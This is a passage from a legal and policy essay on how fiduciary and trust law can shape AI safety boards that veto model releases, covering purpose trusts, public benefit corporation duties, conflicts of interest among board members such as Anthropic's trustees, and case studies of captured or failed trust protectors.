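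Northern Trust reports that Delaware amended the section in 2025. The current wording, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, adds that people do not become beneficiaries merely by receiving money from the trust for its purpose. A laboratory that received a safety grant from such a trust would therefore gain no right to enforce the trust, unless the trust's terms provided one.

Section 3556 fixes the first defect in the bishop's trust but not the second. An enforcer who sues still has to persuade a judge that the trustees departed from the trust's purpose, which is hard if almost anything could serve that purpose. The Delaware Code also allows an enforcer to act either as a fiduciary or not, so a charter should make the enforcer a fiduciary if the founder does not want lawsuits brought for private reasons.

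Some owners already use purpose trusts to hold ordinary businesses. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes trusts that run a company for its employees, customers and community, through decent wages, fair prices and gifts to charity. The decision-makers do not profit directly from higher earnings. Many states' purpose-trust statutes derive from section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code. Its model text suggests a 21-year limit on enforcing such trusts, which is rather short for a mission about humanity's long-term future.

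### A veto held for a mission

The closest model for a safety board that serves a mission is an English charity case, *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (Arden and Briggs, 2020). Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charitable company, in 2002, while they were married. It had more than $4 billion to help children in developing countries. After the marriage broke down, they agreed that Cooper would leave and that the foundation would grant $360 million to a new charity she had founded.

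The grant counted as a payment for Cooper's loss of office, so company law required approval from the foundation's members. Two of the three members, Hohn and Cooper, had conflicts of interest and would not vote, which effectively gave the third, an economist named Marko Lehtimäki, a veto. The foundation's directors asked the High Court to decide for them. The judge approved the grant and ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it, but Lehtimäki wanted to use his own judgement.

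Members of an ordinary company can usually vote as they please. The UK Supreme Court held that Lehtimäki could not, because he was a fiduciary. Lady Arden explained that he owed "single-minded loyalty" to the foundation's charitable purposes, and had to consider only what was best for them. The Court of Appeal had thought he owed this duty to the company instead. The attorney general can enforce the duty, and so can a suitably qualified individual who gets permission.

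A duty to the founders would not have helped Lehtimäki, because Cooper wanted the court to order the vote and Hohn opposed the order. A duty to the charity's purposes gave him a single aim to serve while the founders disagreed. In the AI example, members with a similar duty to prevent catastrophes would refuse consent and ignore the $1.3 billion. The company's managers could not excuse the members for consenting carelessly, because they would not owe the duty to the company.

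The foundation's lawyer objected that the duty would raise awkward questions about whether members had to attend every meeting, investigate before they voted, or pay compensation for a wrong vote. Arden answered that the foundation's constitution could shape the duty. The constitution also limited what members could ask for, and being a fiduciary gave Lehtimäki no extra right to information. A safety board's charter therefore needs to settle the lawyer's questions and give members a right to the information they need.

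The court also ordered Lehtimäki to vote for the grant, but the judges disagreed about why. Lord Briggs and two other judges reasoned that once a court has decided what best serves the charity's purposes, a fiduciary who vetoes it commits "a plain breach of fiduciary duty". Lady Arden thought that a member must do what he honestly believes is best, so a member who disagrees with a judge is not automatically disloyal. She supported the order only as a rare exception, because the founders' quarrel threatened the governance of the charity.

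This part of the case is less likely to affect a safety board. Charity law allowed the foundation's directors to surrender their decision to a court, but a commercial developer's directors have no obvious equivalent. Arden also pointed out that a court cannot use its power over fiduciaries to bind a founder who has kept a personal right of consent. A founder who wants a say in releases can reserve such a right openly and leave the board to serve the mission.

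### Balancing several interests

The foundation's purposes were exclusively charitable, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public benefit. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute (*Public Benefit Corporations*) imposes this duty, but directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person or because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

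Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, and its directors choose the objectives and standards. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly complained that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

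Section 365 also protects directors who strike a poor balance. It treats them as having performed their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If they had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on exculpation and indemnity. A founder who wants a stricter duty should consider reversing that last rule in the certificate of incorporation.

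*Drakes Landing*, decided in July 2026, was the first written Delaware decision on how these duties apply to a change of control. In early 2025, MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was so short of cash that it was about to break the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered new money in a deal that would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. A 2021 financing had valued the shares at $15.50. Converting the debt would raise the two lenders' stake to nearly 85%.

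A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote, but the company never held one. Some stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better deal.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control, the 1986 *Revlon* decision requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they must balance other interests against the price. He did not decide whether a court should still review their decision more closely than usual, because section 365 already protected the committee.

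The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. Their complaint about the search concerned only their own financial interests. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that they also had to allege, but did not, that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Cook dismissed the case. The students whom MPower exists to help took no part in the case, and section 365 gave them no right to bring one.

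*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) says that section 365 works like the business judgment rule, under which courts leave informed and disinterested decisions alone unless they waste the company's assets. The developer's directors in the example could therefore release the model now or wait thirteen weeks, and either choice would probably survive a lawsuit if they had studied all three interests and had no conflict of interest.

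This freedom helps directors who want to protect a mission. In the ABC News article, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk with the public square, the price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. A public benefit corporation's directors could have refused. But section 365 permits directors to protect the mission and does little to require it. It also applies only to directors, so an outside safety board has neither the duty nor the protection unless the charter extends them to it.

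### What Anthropic's trustees undertook

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have to make sure the company strikes the same balance. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, cite Delaware's purpose-trust statute, section 3556, for both the trust's form and its enforcement, so the statute matters here even though Anthropic called the trust a common-law trust.

The trustees' duty is looser than Lehtimäki's because their purpose includes commercial success. If they held a veto over the release in the example, they could weigh the $1.3 billion and might reasonably vote either way. OpenAI's directors could not weigh that money, because they may consider only the mission on safety issues.

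As its designers described it in 2023, Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These enforcers lose money when a release is late, so they have a stronger reason to sue trustees who neglect profit than to sue those who neglect humanity, although some founders and employees who own shares may care a great deal about the mission. A founder who copies this arrangement should check the version of the agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, then add an enforcer who owns no shares.

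### The present public and future people

A charter could avoid the word "mission" and make members serve the public directly. In the example, they would then refuse consent, though the decision is close. Releasing the model now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. Waiting means 900 expected deaths, 500 from a disaster and 400 among patients. If waiting would instead kill 600 patients, the total would be 1,100 and the board should consent. Real boards will rarely have estimates good enough to settle a case like this.

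The public also has no obvious way to enforce the duty. An attorney general can act for a charity, but a commercial safety board is not a charity. Under an earlier version of Delaware's law on purpose trusts, people with an interest in a trust's purpose could ask the court to appoint an enforcer, but those with only "a general public interest" could not. A charter that serves the public should therefore name someone to represent the public.

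Family trusts often include a settlor's unborn descendants as beneficiaries, and courts can appoint someone to represent them. But descendants are a limited group who can eventually speak for themselves, whereas "future people" could mean everyone who will ever live. The 2012 Delaware text lets a settlor name an enforcer who is not yet born, but it gives the enforcer no guidance on what people in 2150 would want.

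A board that served only future people would also be too cautious. Whether a diagnostic model appeared in March or June of this year makes little difference to someone born in 2150, but a permanent disaster could matter a great deal. Suppose a disaster would prevent a billion future lives. Cutting its chance by one in a million would then be worth 1,000 lives on average, more than the 400 patients who would die during a thirteen-week delay. The board could justify one delay after another in this way. Future people's interests fit better in a written mission, where the drafter can count only permanent harms to them and set an acceptable level of risk.

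| Members serve | Who could enforce the duty | Vote in the example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company, through its directors | Consent | Managers can punish refusals and overlook careless consents |
| Stockholders | Stockholders | Consent | Harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money |
| Founders | The founders | Whatever the founders currently want | A founder may be the person asking for consent |
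| A mission | The attorney general for a charity; an enforcer for a purpose trust | Refuse, if the mission is to prevent catastrophes | A vague mission is hard to enforce |
| The present public | Nobody, unless the charter names someone | Refuse, narrowly | Some people gain and others bear the risk |
| Future people | Nobody, unless the charter names someone | Refuse, perhaps repeatedly | Almost any delay looks worthwhile |

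### Does a duty to everyone bind anyone?

A board that owes duties to everyone can defend almost any decision. It can justify consent by citing the patients who would benefit, or refusal by citing the people at risk. Critics conclude that such broad duties bind no one. Section 365 partly supports this criticism, since it lets directors reach opposite decisions on the same facts and gives the public no claim.

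The objection has less force when a member is disloyal. The rules against self-interest and misuse of the veto bind her however many people she serves, and a judge can enforce them without deciding who should have benefited from the release. A broad duty does not control honest but poor choices between the people it covers, though a charter can help control them.

One remedy is to rank the interests in the charter, which might put protection from catastrophe first, other effects on the public second and the developer's survival third, and leave out profit. A strict ranking would be unworkable because nearly every powerful model carries some tiny risk of catastrophe, so the first interest would always override the others. The charter therefore needs a threshold. If preventing catastrophe takes priority only when the risk exceeds 1 in 2,000, the board in the example must refuse today but may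 weigh the benefit to patients once the safeguards have halved the risk. Nobody can measure such a risk exactly, but a member who believes it is 1 in 1,000 and still consents has clearly broken the rule.

A narrow written purpose excludes some interests, such as jobs or the share price. But a purpose that mentions only preventing harm gives members no reason ever to consent to a release, so the purpose should also mention the public benefits of a release or state how much risk is acceptable.

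The charter can also impose duties of process, which could require members to gather evidence about each interest, hear from the people affected and record their reasons. Greco and Guarnera advise public benefit corporations to show in their minutes and board papers that directors considered all three interests. Courts find such duties relatively easy to check, but *Drakes Landing* shows how a plaintiff can fail by attacking the board's work on only one interest. A charter can avoid that result by making a decision invalid if the board failed to inform itself about even one listed interest.

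A board can still follow a careful process and make a terrible decision. The narrow purpose is probably the most important of the three remedies, because members can't rank interests or gather evidence about them until they know which interests count.

### Patients who gain and strangers who bear the risk

Even a well-drafted purpose leaves conflicts between members of the public. The 400 patients may know who they are and can organise, hire lawyers and talk to journalists, while the people a disaster might kill don't know who they are. If the risk were spread evenly over eight billion people, each would face about a one-in-eight-million chance of dying, which is too small to motivate most people to attend a hearing. A board that listened only to those who complained would hear mostly from the patients and the developer.

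Trustees of family trusts make similar choices on a smaller scale. If they pay for one grandchild's surgery, less remains for the others. In *A v C*, Briggs and Richards accepted that trustees of a discretionary trust have "authority to discriminate" between beneficiaries. The trustees must consider everyone who might receive money, but may then pay some and not others. A protector who judges such payments shares that authority.

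Safety board members with the same authority would breach their duty by refusing to look at one group's evidence, but not merely by voting against that group after considering its evidence fairly.

The comparison with a discretionary trust is limited because a dangerous model could injure people who already had a right to be safe. A grandchild in such a trust has no right to a payment, so the trustees take nothing from her when they pay her cousin instead. Even if the charter authorises members to accept some risk to strangers, a stranger who is injured keeps the right to sue the developer.

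A clause that creates a duty to the mission and authorises these choices might read:

> Members owe their duties under this charter to the Purpose, not to the Company, its stockholders, its founders or any other person. They shall consider everyone whom a release could materially help or harm, including people not yet born, and may favour some over others. They shall not consent to a release if they believe its chance of causing Catastrophic Harm exceeds 1 in 2,000. The Enforcer may bring proceedings to make members perform these duties.

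If any members are also directors of the company, this clause does not remove the duties they owe as directors, so the certificate of incorporation may need a matching rule.

In the example, the clause requires the board to refuse a full release now, and the patients have no claim against its members. But the members should first ask the managers whether only hospitals could use the model during the thirteen weeks. If this restriction brought the risk below the threshold, the board could consent to the limited release, and many of the 400 patients might not have to wait.

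## Handling conflicts of interest among board members

A safety board member's savings, employer or job prospects can give her a reason to vote against the mission she serves. Fiduciary law addresses such conflicts through the no-conflict and no-profit rules, which judges apply even to people who acted honestly.

### Why honesty is no defence

The best-known example is *Boardman v Phipps*, which the House of Lords decided in 1966. A family trust owned a minority stake in a poorly run textile company. The trust's solicitor, Boardman, and one of the beneficiaries learned a good deal about the company while acting for the trust, and thought they could improve it. The trust was not going to buy more shares, so the two men bought control with their own money. They made a large profit, and the trust's shares rose in value too. Another beneficiary sued. Nobody doubted the men's honesty, but the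 judges ordered them, by three to two, to hand over the profit, less a generous allowance for their work.

The rule is strict because nobody can reliably tell whether temptation changed a decision. A board member who owns shares in the developer may sincerely believe that a new model is safe, and may be right. But she can't prove that she would have voted the same way without the shares, and she may not even know.

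In *Rukhadze*, the 2025 case about a diverted business opportunity, the managers asked the UK Supreme Court to depart from *Boardman*, arguing that the rule was old-fashioned and sometimes excessively harsh. The court kept it. The managers had earned around $170 million and had to pay over all of it except a 25% allowance for their work, according to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). A claimant needs to show only a sufficient link between the profit and the fiduciary's duty, as 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) explains. The fiduciary cannot escape liability by showing that the person she served would have let her keep the money if she had asked.

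The judges disagreed about the rule's scope. The majority asked whether the profit came from the fiduciary's position. Lord Leggatt preferred a narrower rule, which the UK Supreme Court summarises as a ban on using property, information or opportunities that belong to the person the fiduciary serves. Suppose a developer pays a board member $50,000 to give a speech because she is on the board. She would probably have to hand over the fee under the majority's rule, but under Lord Leggatt's she could argue that her speeches never belonged to the mission.

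Neither case binds a Delaware court, so a charter should write out both rules. It should also say who receives any improper profit that a member has to give up. In a family trust the money belongs to the trust, but a board that exists only by contract may have no fund to receive it. If a member repaid a speaking fee to the developer that paid it, the developer would just get its own money back.

### The protector who withheld the accounts

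A founder may deliberately appoint someone with a conflict, as the settlor of a family trust sometimes does. A court dealt with this kind of conflict in the Bermuda case that showed the limits of a "no fiduciary duty" clause. One beneficiary was potentially entitled to 35% of the trust, which was worth about $1 billion, and the protector was entitled to the other 65%.

The deed barred the trustees from giving anyone information about the trust without the protector's prior written consent, although the protector could demand the accounts for himself. The other beneficiary first asked for information in October 2009. Almost two years later, the trustees' solicitors replied that they could release nothing without the protector's consent. The protector offered a copy of the trust deed on conditions but refused everything else. The beneficiary went to court in December 2011 and obtained the deed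 only during the case.

In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of an Application for Information about a Trust* (2013), the chief justice held that the information clause was valid, partly because it did not stop a court from ordering disclosure. But he found that the arrangement had broken down in practice and ordered the trustees to produce documents under a confidentiality agreement. The protector appealed and lost in November 2013, four years after the first request.

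Evans (2014) gave the appeal court's reasons in *In the matter of an Application for Information about a Trust*. The court held that a protector who is also a beneficiary cannot refuse consent where a protector with no stake would not be justified in refusing. This protector had given no reasons, and his refusal apparently had nothing to do with running the trust properly. The court did not disqualify him for having a conflict, because nobody claimed that his appointment was improper.

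The protector's lawyer argued that a man with 65% of the fund could be expected to supervise the trustees for everyone's benefit. The Bermuda judges were not persuaded. His stake gave him a reason to watch the trustees, but no reason to let the other beneficiary do so. AI developers sometimes make an argument like the lawyer's for paying overseers in shares, saying that people with a stake will watch more carefully.

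For any conflict it permits, a charter could adopt the Bermuda test, which is whether a member without the conflict could have justified the same vote. The test is weaker for model releases than for accounts. Courts have long expected trustees to show beneficiaries the accounts, so a blanket refusal looks odd. But reasonable people disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a member who owns shares in a rival developer can nearly always find a respectable reason to veto it. It is therefore safer to keep people with serious conflicts off the board.

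### Pay and the board's budget

Members and their technical staff need to be paid, and the developer is the obvious one to pay them. If the developer also decides each year how much to pay and whom to keep, a member who refuses consent risks her income.

Suppose a member earns $100,000 a year and hopes to serve for four more years. If a refusal makes her 50 percentage points more likely to lose her seat, it costs her $200,000 on average. In the earlier liability example, a cost of that size raised her threshold for refusing a model from a 10% risk to a 30% risk. The possible loss of her seat would have the same effect without a lawsuit, and perhaps without anyone at the company speaking to her about it.

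The charter can fix each member's pay for the whole term and draw it from a fund that the developer cannot reclaim. Meta funded its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust but has only a limited obligation to add money, so the Board's independence weakens as the money runs out. A fund for an AI safety board should cover several years and include the cost of testing models. Ten years' funding at $10 million a year would cost as much as delaying the release in the running example by one week. A board with guaranteed money may grow lazy, so someone outside the developer should audit its spending.

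### Shares, grants and outside ties

A board member who owns shares in the developer has a reason to consent to a release, while one who owns shares in a rival has a reason to refuse. Investors and cloud computing suppliers also gain or lose from a release, so a charter should treat shares in those companies the same way. Anthropic's January announcement of a new trustee states that new trustees have no financial stake in the company (Anthropic, 2026). In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic says the trust is intended to be a body of "financially disinterested trustees".

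A complete ban on board members owning shares in the developer is simple and usually costs a new member little, because she can sell hers. The ban should also cover options, promises of future shares and any of these held by a spouse. If the developer is publicly traded, however, a member may own a small stake through a pension fund. If she has $1 million in a broad fund and the developer makes up 3% of it, her indirect stake is $30,000, and a 5% fall in the developer's share price costs her $1,500. Because stakes like this are so small, the charter can reasonably exempt diversified funds.

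Selling shares doesn't remove a conflict that comes through a board member's employer. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. Kahn mentions reports that the company could be worth more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion. Two of Anthropic's trustees, including the chair, run nonprofits. Kahn describes the fund as separate from the trust and mentions no gift to any trustee's organisation. Even so, a trustee who owns no shares might hesitate to anger a possible donor to their nonprofit.

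Grants, free computing time and early access to models also create conflicts of interest for university researchers. A charter should treat a large grant to a member's laboratory much like a payment to the member, because her staff and reputation may depend on it. The charter could bar the developer, and any fund the developer created, from giving money to a member's employer while she serves. That may be too strict for a large university, where a grant to the music department has little to do with a physicist's vote, so the charter could exempt grants that the member neither requested nor benefits from.

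Ties to a customer are usually weaker. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined Anthropic's trust on October 21, 2026, less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an AI adviser to its largest faculty. He had helped the faculty get access to Anthropic's Claude and other models. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he remains on the faculty's AI committee. He referred the newspaper's questions to Anthropic.

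The more direct conflict would arise at Harvard, if the committee had to choose between Claude and a competitor. On the trust, Stubbs helps choose directors, and a university's wish for better software is unlikely to affect that choice much. It would probably be enough for him to disclose the tie and stay out of any decision about buying from Anthropic.

Excluding everyone with ties to the AI industry would leave few candidates who understand the technology. Two of the first three members of Harvard's programme for professors who also work in industry work in AI, one at OpenAI and one for Google. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has already lost experts for related reasons. Paul Christiano left in 2024 before he took charge of the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny had left months earlier because of a potential conflict, or the appearance of one, according to *Maybe Anthropic's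 Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post. The post describes them as the trust's two AI safety experts, and the trust had replaced neither by the end of May. A board can still use experts with conflicts as advisers if it knows about their ties and gives them no vote.

### Sitting on both boards

Someone who sits on both a company's board and the board that supervises it helps make proposals and then helps decide whether to allow them. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every director of OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation also sits on the company's board. The article gives no explanation from OpenAI for the overlap.

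Directors who sit on both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board learn of a problem at the company as soon as its board does, and managers cannot easily give the two boards different accounts. OpenAI's rule that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues removes much of the conflict there. The conflict remains for other decisions that need the Foundation's consent, such as a sale of the company's assets, because the shared directors must weigh stockholders' returns in their company role while also serving a charity.

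A director who sits on both boards is a poor second check, even if the duties are identical. If the same people vote on both boards using the same evidence, they catch almost nothing in the second vote that they missed in the first.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, cannot be a director of the company, which prevents a conflict between the two roles. A charter could apply this rule to every member of a safety board. Members would receive the same information as the company's directors but would not vote on the company's proposals. If a founder insists that some people sit on both boards, those people should not vote on the veto, and the safety board needs enough other members to decide without them.

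### Moving to a job at the developer

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026. On August 4, the company named him its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. Cuéllar had taken over a Stanford research centre only in July and was to leave it on August 10, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

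In its announcement, Anthropic said it chose Cuéllar for his career in law, international security and public institutions. Amodei said she couldn't think of anyone better prepared to work with governments and civil society. Cuéllar said that democracies must set the terms on which AI advances, and that there was "no more consequential place" to shape that work. The company said he had stepped down from the trust to take the job and the trust would choose a successor under its normal process. The announcement does not mention a waiting period, when the talks began, or whether he stood aside from the trust's work during them. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the job affected any decision he made as a trustee.

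The trustees elect directors who supervise the executives, and the executives can offer the trustees jobs. This conflict of interest would exist for any trustee, however honest. If a trustee is hired, the remaining trustees may notice, and any who want a similar post have some reason to stay on good terms with management.

The no-profit rule helps only a little. In *Rukhadze*, the majority confirmed that a former fiduciary must hand over later profits that came from the old position. The rule would therefore cover a member who learns of a business opportunity at a board meeting and resigns to pursue it. But a salary is normally payment for new work, and a court would be unlikely to order a former member to hand it over without proof that the job was a reward for a vote.

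A cooling-off period addresses the problem without requiring anyone to prove a motive. With a twelve-month rule, Cuéllar could not have started until August 2027. A company can't easily keep an executive post open that long, so an implied offer is worth less to a member who is about to vote. The rule should also cover consulting contracts and jobs at the developer's affiliates, or the company could use either to get around it.

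Some good candidates will not join a board if they are barred from working for the developer afterward, and a former member may do useful safety work there. A waiting period of one or two years seems a fair compromise, perhaps with the board's fund paying part of the member's fee during that time. Government jobs need no general ban, since a move like Christiano's does not put the former member on the developer's payroll.

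A waiting period before former board members can work for the developer may be hard to enforce in California, where many AI developers are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code generally voids contracts that stop someone from working in a lawful profession. The developer should therefore promise not to hire former members, rather than members promising not to work there, although a court might strike down the developer's promise too. Paying members over several years and withholding part of the fee until the waiting period ends would give them a financial reason to comply, but the same statute could be used to challenge that arrangement.

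A board member who leaves to work for the developer has a conflict of interest before she resigns. Once she discusses a job with the developer, or decides to seek one, she should tell the board and stop voting. The charter should also require the developer to report the talks, because she may convince herself that an informal conversation does not need to be disclosed.

### Disclosure and recusal

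Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it, since a board can't manage a conflict it doesn't know about. Each member should list her financial interests, her employer's links to the developer and any recent job talks before she joins, then update the list whenever anything changes. Publishing the list lets journalists and rivals spot omissions. But disclosure doesn't remove the temptation, and a member who has declared her shares may feel freer to vote in ways that raise their value.

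Recusal, where a member takes no part in a decision, can change the result in ways the charter's drafter did not intend. If the charter requires three votes for consent on a five-member board, each recusal has the same effect as a vote to refuse. If it requires only a majority of the members voting, a few members can end up deciding whether to veto.

| Members recused | Needed if the charter requires three votes | Needed if it requires a majority of those voting |
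|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Two | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Three | Consent is impossible | 2 of 2 |
| Four | Consent is impossible | 1 of 1 |

In *Lehtimäki*, conflicts of interest left one member of the charity with sole control of the veto. A developer could also exploit the majority rule by offering consulting work to members it expects to vote no, since the offer alone might require them to recuse themselves.

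Alternates solve most of the problems that arise when a board member has a conflict of interest. The board can choose two or three people in advance who meet the same independence rules, receive the same papers and vote when a regular member cannot. A member with a conflict should stay out of the discussion as well as the vote, because a respected colleague can influence the others without voting. A member who has to recuse herself repeatedly should resign.

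### When no beneficiary can consent

Adult beneficiaries of a family trust can consent to a protector's conflict of interest. A purpose trust such as Anthropic's has no beneficiaries, so even a trustee who discloses everything has nobody to ask for consent. Under *Rukhadze*, the trustee also cannot argue that humanity would have consented if it could.

Under section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, the trust's terms or a court can also authorise a trustee to deal with trust property for personal gain. A charter can likewise approve harmless conflicts in advance, such as a reasonable fee, a pension fund that owns some of the developer's shares, or a paid subscription to the developer's chatbot. But a clause permitting "any interest a member discloses" would remove most of the protection against conflicts.

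If a conflict arises that the charter did not foresee, the members without a conflict could rule on it within a day and would know the facts. But they might be lenient in the hope that their colleagues will do the same for them next year. They are suited to minor cases, such as a member's invitation to a conference that the developer sponsors.

The enforcer is a better choice to approve serious conflicts, because an enforcer who already owes a duty to the mission can judge whether a conflict would harm it. But someone who approved a conflict may be reluctant to sue over it later, so the approval should be in writing and cover only the facts the member disclosed. The developer should not approve conflicts, even if it is an enforcer. Under the 2023 description of Anthropic's trust, the company is one of the enforcers, and letting it approve conflicts would allow it to excuse ties it had created.

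A court is more independent but slower. In the Bermuda case about the protector's role, Briggs and Richards record that the trustees asked for approval of their preliminary plan on June 22, 2020, and received it on October 23. The same delay would cost the developer in the example about $1.8 billion. A court could still approve a lasting arrangement, such as an unusual source of funding, well before any release depends on it. Trustees usually have a right to ask a court for such directions, but a board created by contract may not.

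An attorney general could fill this role at a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation. A legislature that creates commercial safety boards could assign it to a regulator.

A clause that combines these remedies might read:

> Members must not accept any payment or other benefit from the Company, a Competitor or a Major Supplier, or own shares in them except through diversified funds. The Board Fund must pay members' fees. A member who has a conflict, or who discusses future work with the Company, must report it to the Board and the Enforcer within one day and take no part in any affected decision. An Alternate must vote instead. The Enforcer may approve a conflict in advance, in writing and after full disclosure, but may not approve a holding of shares or a payment for a vote. The Company must not employ or pay a former member for 24 months after the member leaves. Members must pay any unauthorised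 profit to the Board Fund.

Under this clause, a member who owned shares in a rival would have to sell them before she joined. If she inherited more during the week of a vote, she would have to report them within a day and let an alternate take her place while she sold them. If the developer is publicly traded, she should also ask a lawyer before selling anything, because knowing how the board is about to vote may make the sale illegal insider trading.

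## How protectors and mission boards have been captured or have failed

Protectors and mission boards have failed in four main ways. Some served the wrong person. This is called capture when that person is the one they were meant to check or another outsider. Others did nothing while harm occurred, some overreached, and some made decisions they were legally entitled to make but could not enforce. Fiduciary duties work well against disloyalty but only partly against idleness and overreach. They do almost nothing to help a board whose decisions other people can defeat.

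### A settlor who was his own protector

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom, once one of Russia's largest private banks. The bank became insolvent, and he fled Russia in January 2011, just after criminal investigations began. Over the next two years he had a New Zealand solicitor set up five discretionary trusts, most of which held property. One owned Old Battersea House in London, which had cost £12 million. According to the High Court of Justice's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), the bank and its liquidator claimed he owed them more than $1 billion.

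On paper the trustees owned the property, but Pugachev was both a beneficiary and the protector of each trust. The trustees needed his consent to pay anything out, add or remove beneficiaries, or change the deed. He could also replace the trustees "with or without cause" (HSF Kramer, *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership*, 2017). The solicitor ran the trusts with two of Pugachev's associates, one from the bank's legal department and one from his family office, who followed his instructions.

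Mr Justice Birss held that Pugachev's powers as protector were personal, so he could use them selfishly. Pugachev could refuse every payment to the other beneficiaries and dismiss any trustee who resisted. The judge concluded that Pugachev had never really given the property away. Birss also found that Pugachev meant the trusts to mislead people about who owned the property, so he would have treated them as shams if the powers had been fiduciary.

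The deeds also provided that if a court ordered Pugachev to do something against his will, his son would temporarily replace him as protector. Pugachev could then truthfully tell the court that he had no powers to use. Birss called this "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof".

The protector of the Pugachev trusts did what the settlor wanted, so the fault was in their design. An AI developer would have the same fault if its founder ran the company and could dismiss any member of the safety board. A rule that nobody may hold a veto over their own proposals, or choose who holds it, would have revealed this fault at the start. Drafters should also distrust any clause that suspends or transfers the veto when a court or regulator intervenes.

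Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* points out that, after this decision, the same powers may be personal for one protector and fiduciary for another. A founder who keeps a veto and later passes it to an outside board should therefore write out the board's duties separately. Otherwise, the members might claim the founder's freedom to act selfishly.

### Loyalty to the settlor or to a business

A protector can serve the wrong person in good faith. In 2012 some beneficiaries of two Jersey trusts asked the Royal Court to remove their protector, who believed his job was to make sure the settlors got what they had wanted. Ogier's *Removal of Protectors* (2013) reports that he insisted on getting too involved in managing the trusts. Yet he went along with the trustee when it deposited the proceeds of a large investment portfolio at a bank in its own corporate group. Mondaq's *Clarity on the scope of a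 trust protector's responsibilities* describes him as overactive in some respects and neglectful in others.

The court reasoned that trustees need only consider a settlor's wishes, so a protector's duty could go no further than making sure the trustees consider them. From the moment the protector took office, his paramount duty was to the beneficiaries. The court accepted that he had acted honestly throughout, but removed him because his relations with most of the adult beneficiaries had broken down and the trusts were suffering. Ogier adds that the protector had also told the court he had a duty to safeguard the beneficiaries' interests.

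A founder who chooses board members for their loyalty to him or her risks the same confusion. The members may ask what the founder would have wanted when they should be examining the model. A clause stating that members owe their duties to the mission and not to the founders would have prevented the Jersey protector's mistake.

The competing loyalty may also be to a business. In *Billevese Trust*, a 2025 Guernsey case described on the legal website Mondaq, a financial planner recommended that a trust replace its investment managers. One group of protectors, including a member with a financial interest in the existing managers, opposed the change. The court removed the group without needing to find misconduct, partly because nobody had managed that conflict of interest. If the protector with the interest had disclosed it and stood aside when the planner reported, the others could have judged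 the advice on its merits.

Both courts asked what the beneficiaries' welfare required, and both were willing to remove protectors when a breakdown in relations harmed the trust. This test would be risky for a safety board, because a developer that resented a refusal could start a quarrel with the members and then cite it as grounds for removing them.

### A protector who stood by while the money went

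A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean, a 24-year-old from Missouri, quadriplegic. His lawyers put his settlement of about $1.7 million into a trust to supplement his public benefits for the rest of his life, an estimated 27 years. Bove's *The trust protector in the US* reports that the trust was bankrupt after 18 months of spending.

The protector was Michael Ponder, the lawyer who had handled the accident case. The deed made him a fiduciary but excused him from liability for acts in good faith. He could remove a trustee and choose a successor, but had no veto over spending. Midpage's *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust* (2013) records that Ponder had appointed one of the trustees, Patrick Davis. Davis, another injury lawyer, had referred McLean's case to Ponder. McLean's mother, who later became trustee, sued Ponder for failing to stop the spending. *Section 23.8 Trust Protectors* (2014),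 from a guide to estate administration, mentions the allegation that Ponder held back because he had a business relationship with the trustees.

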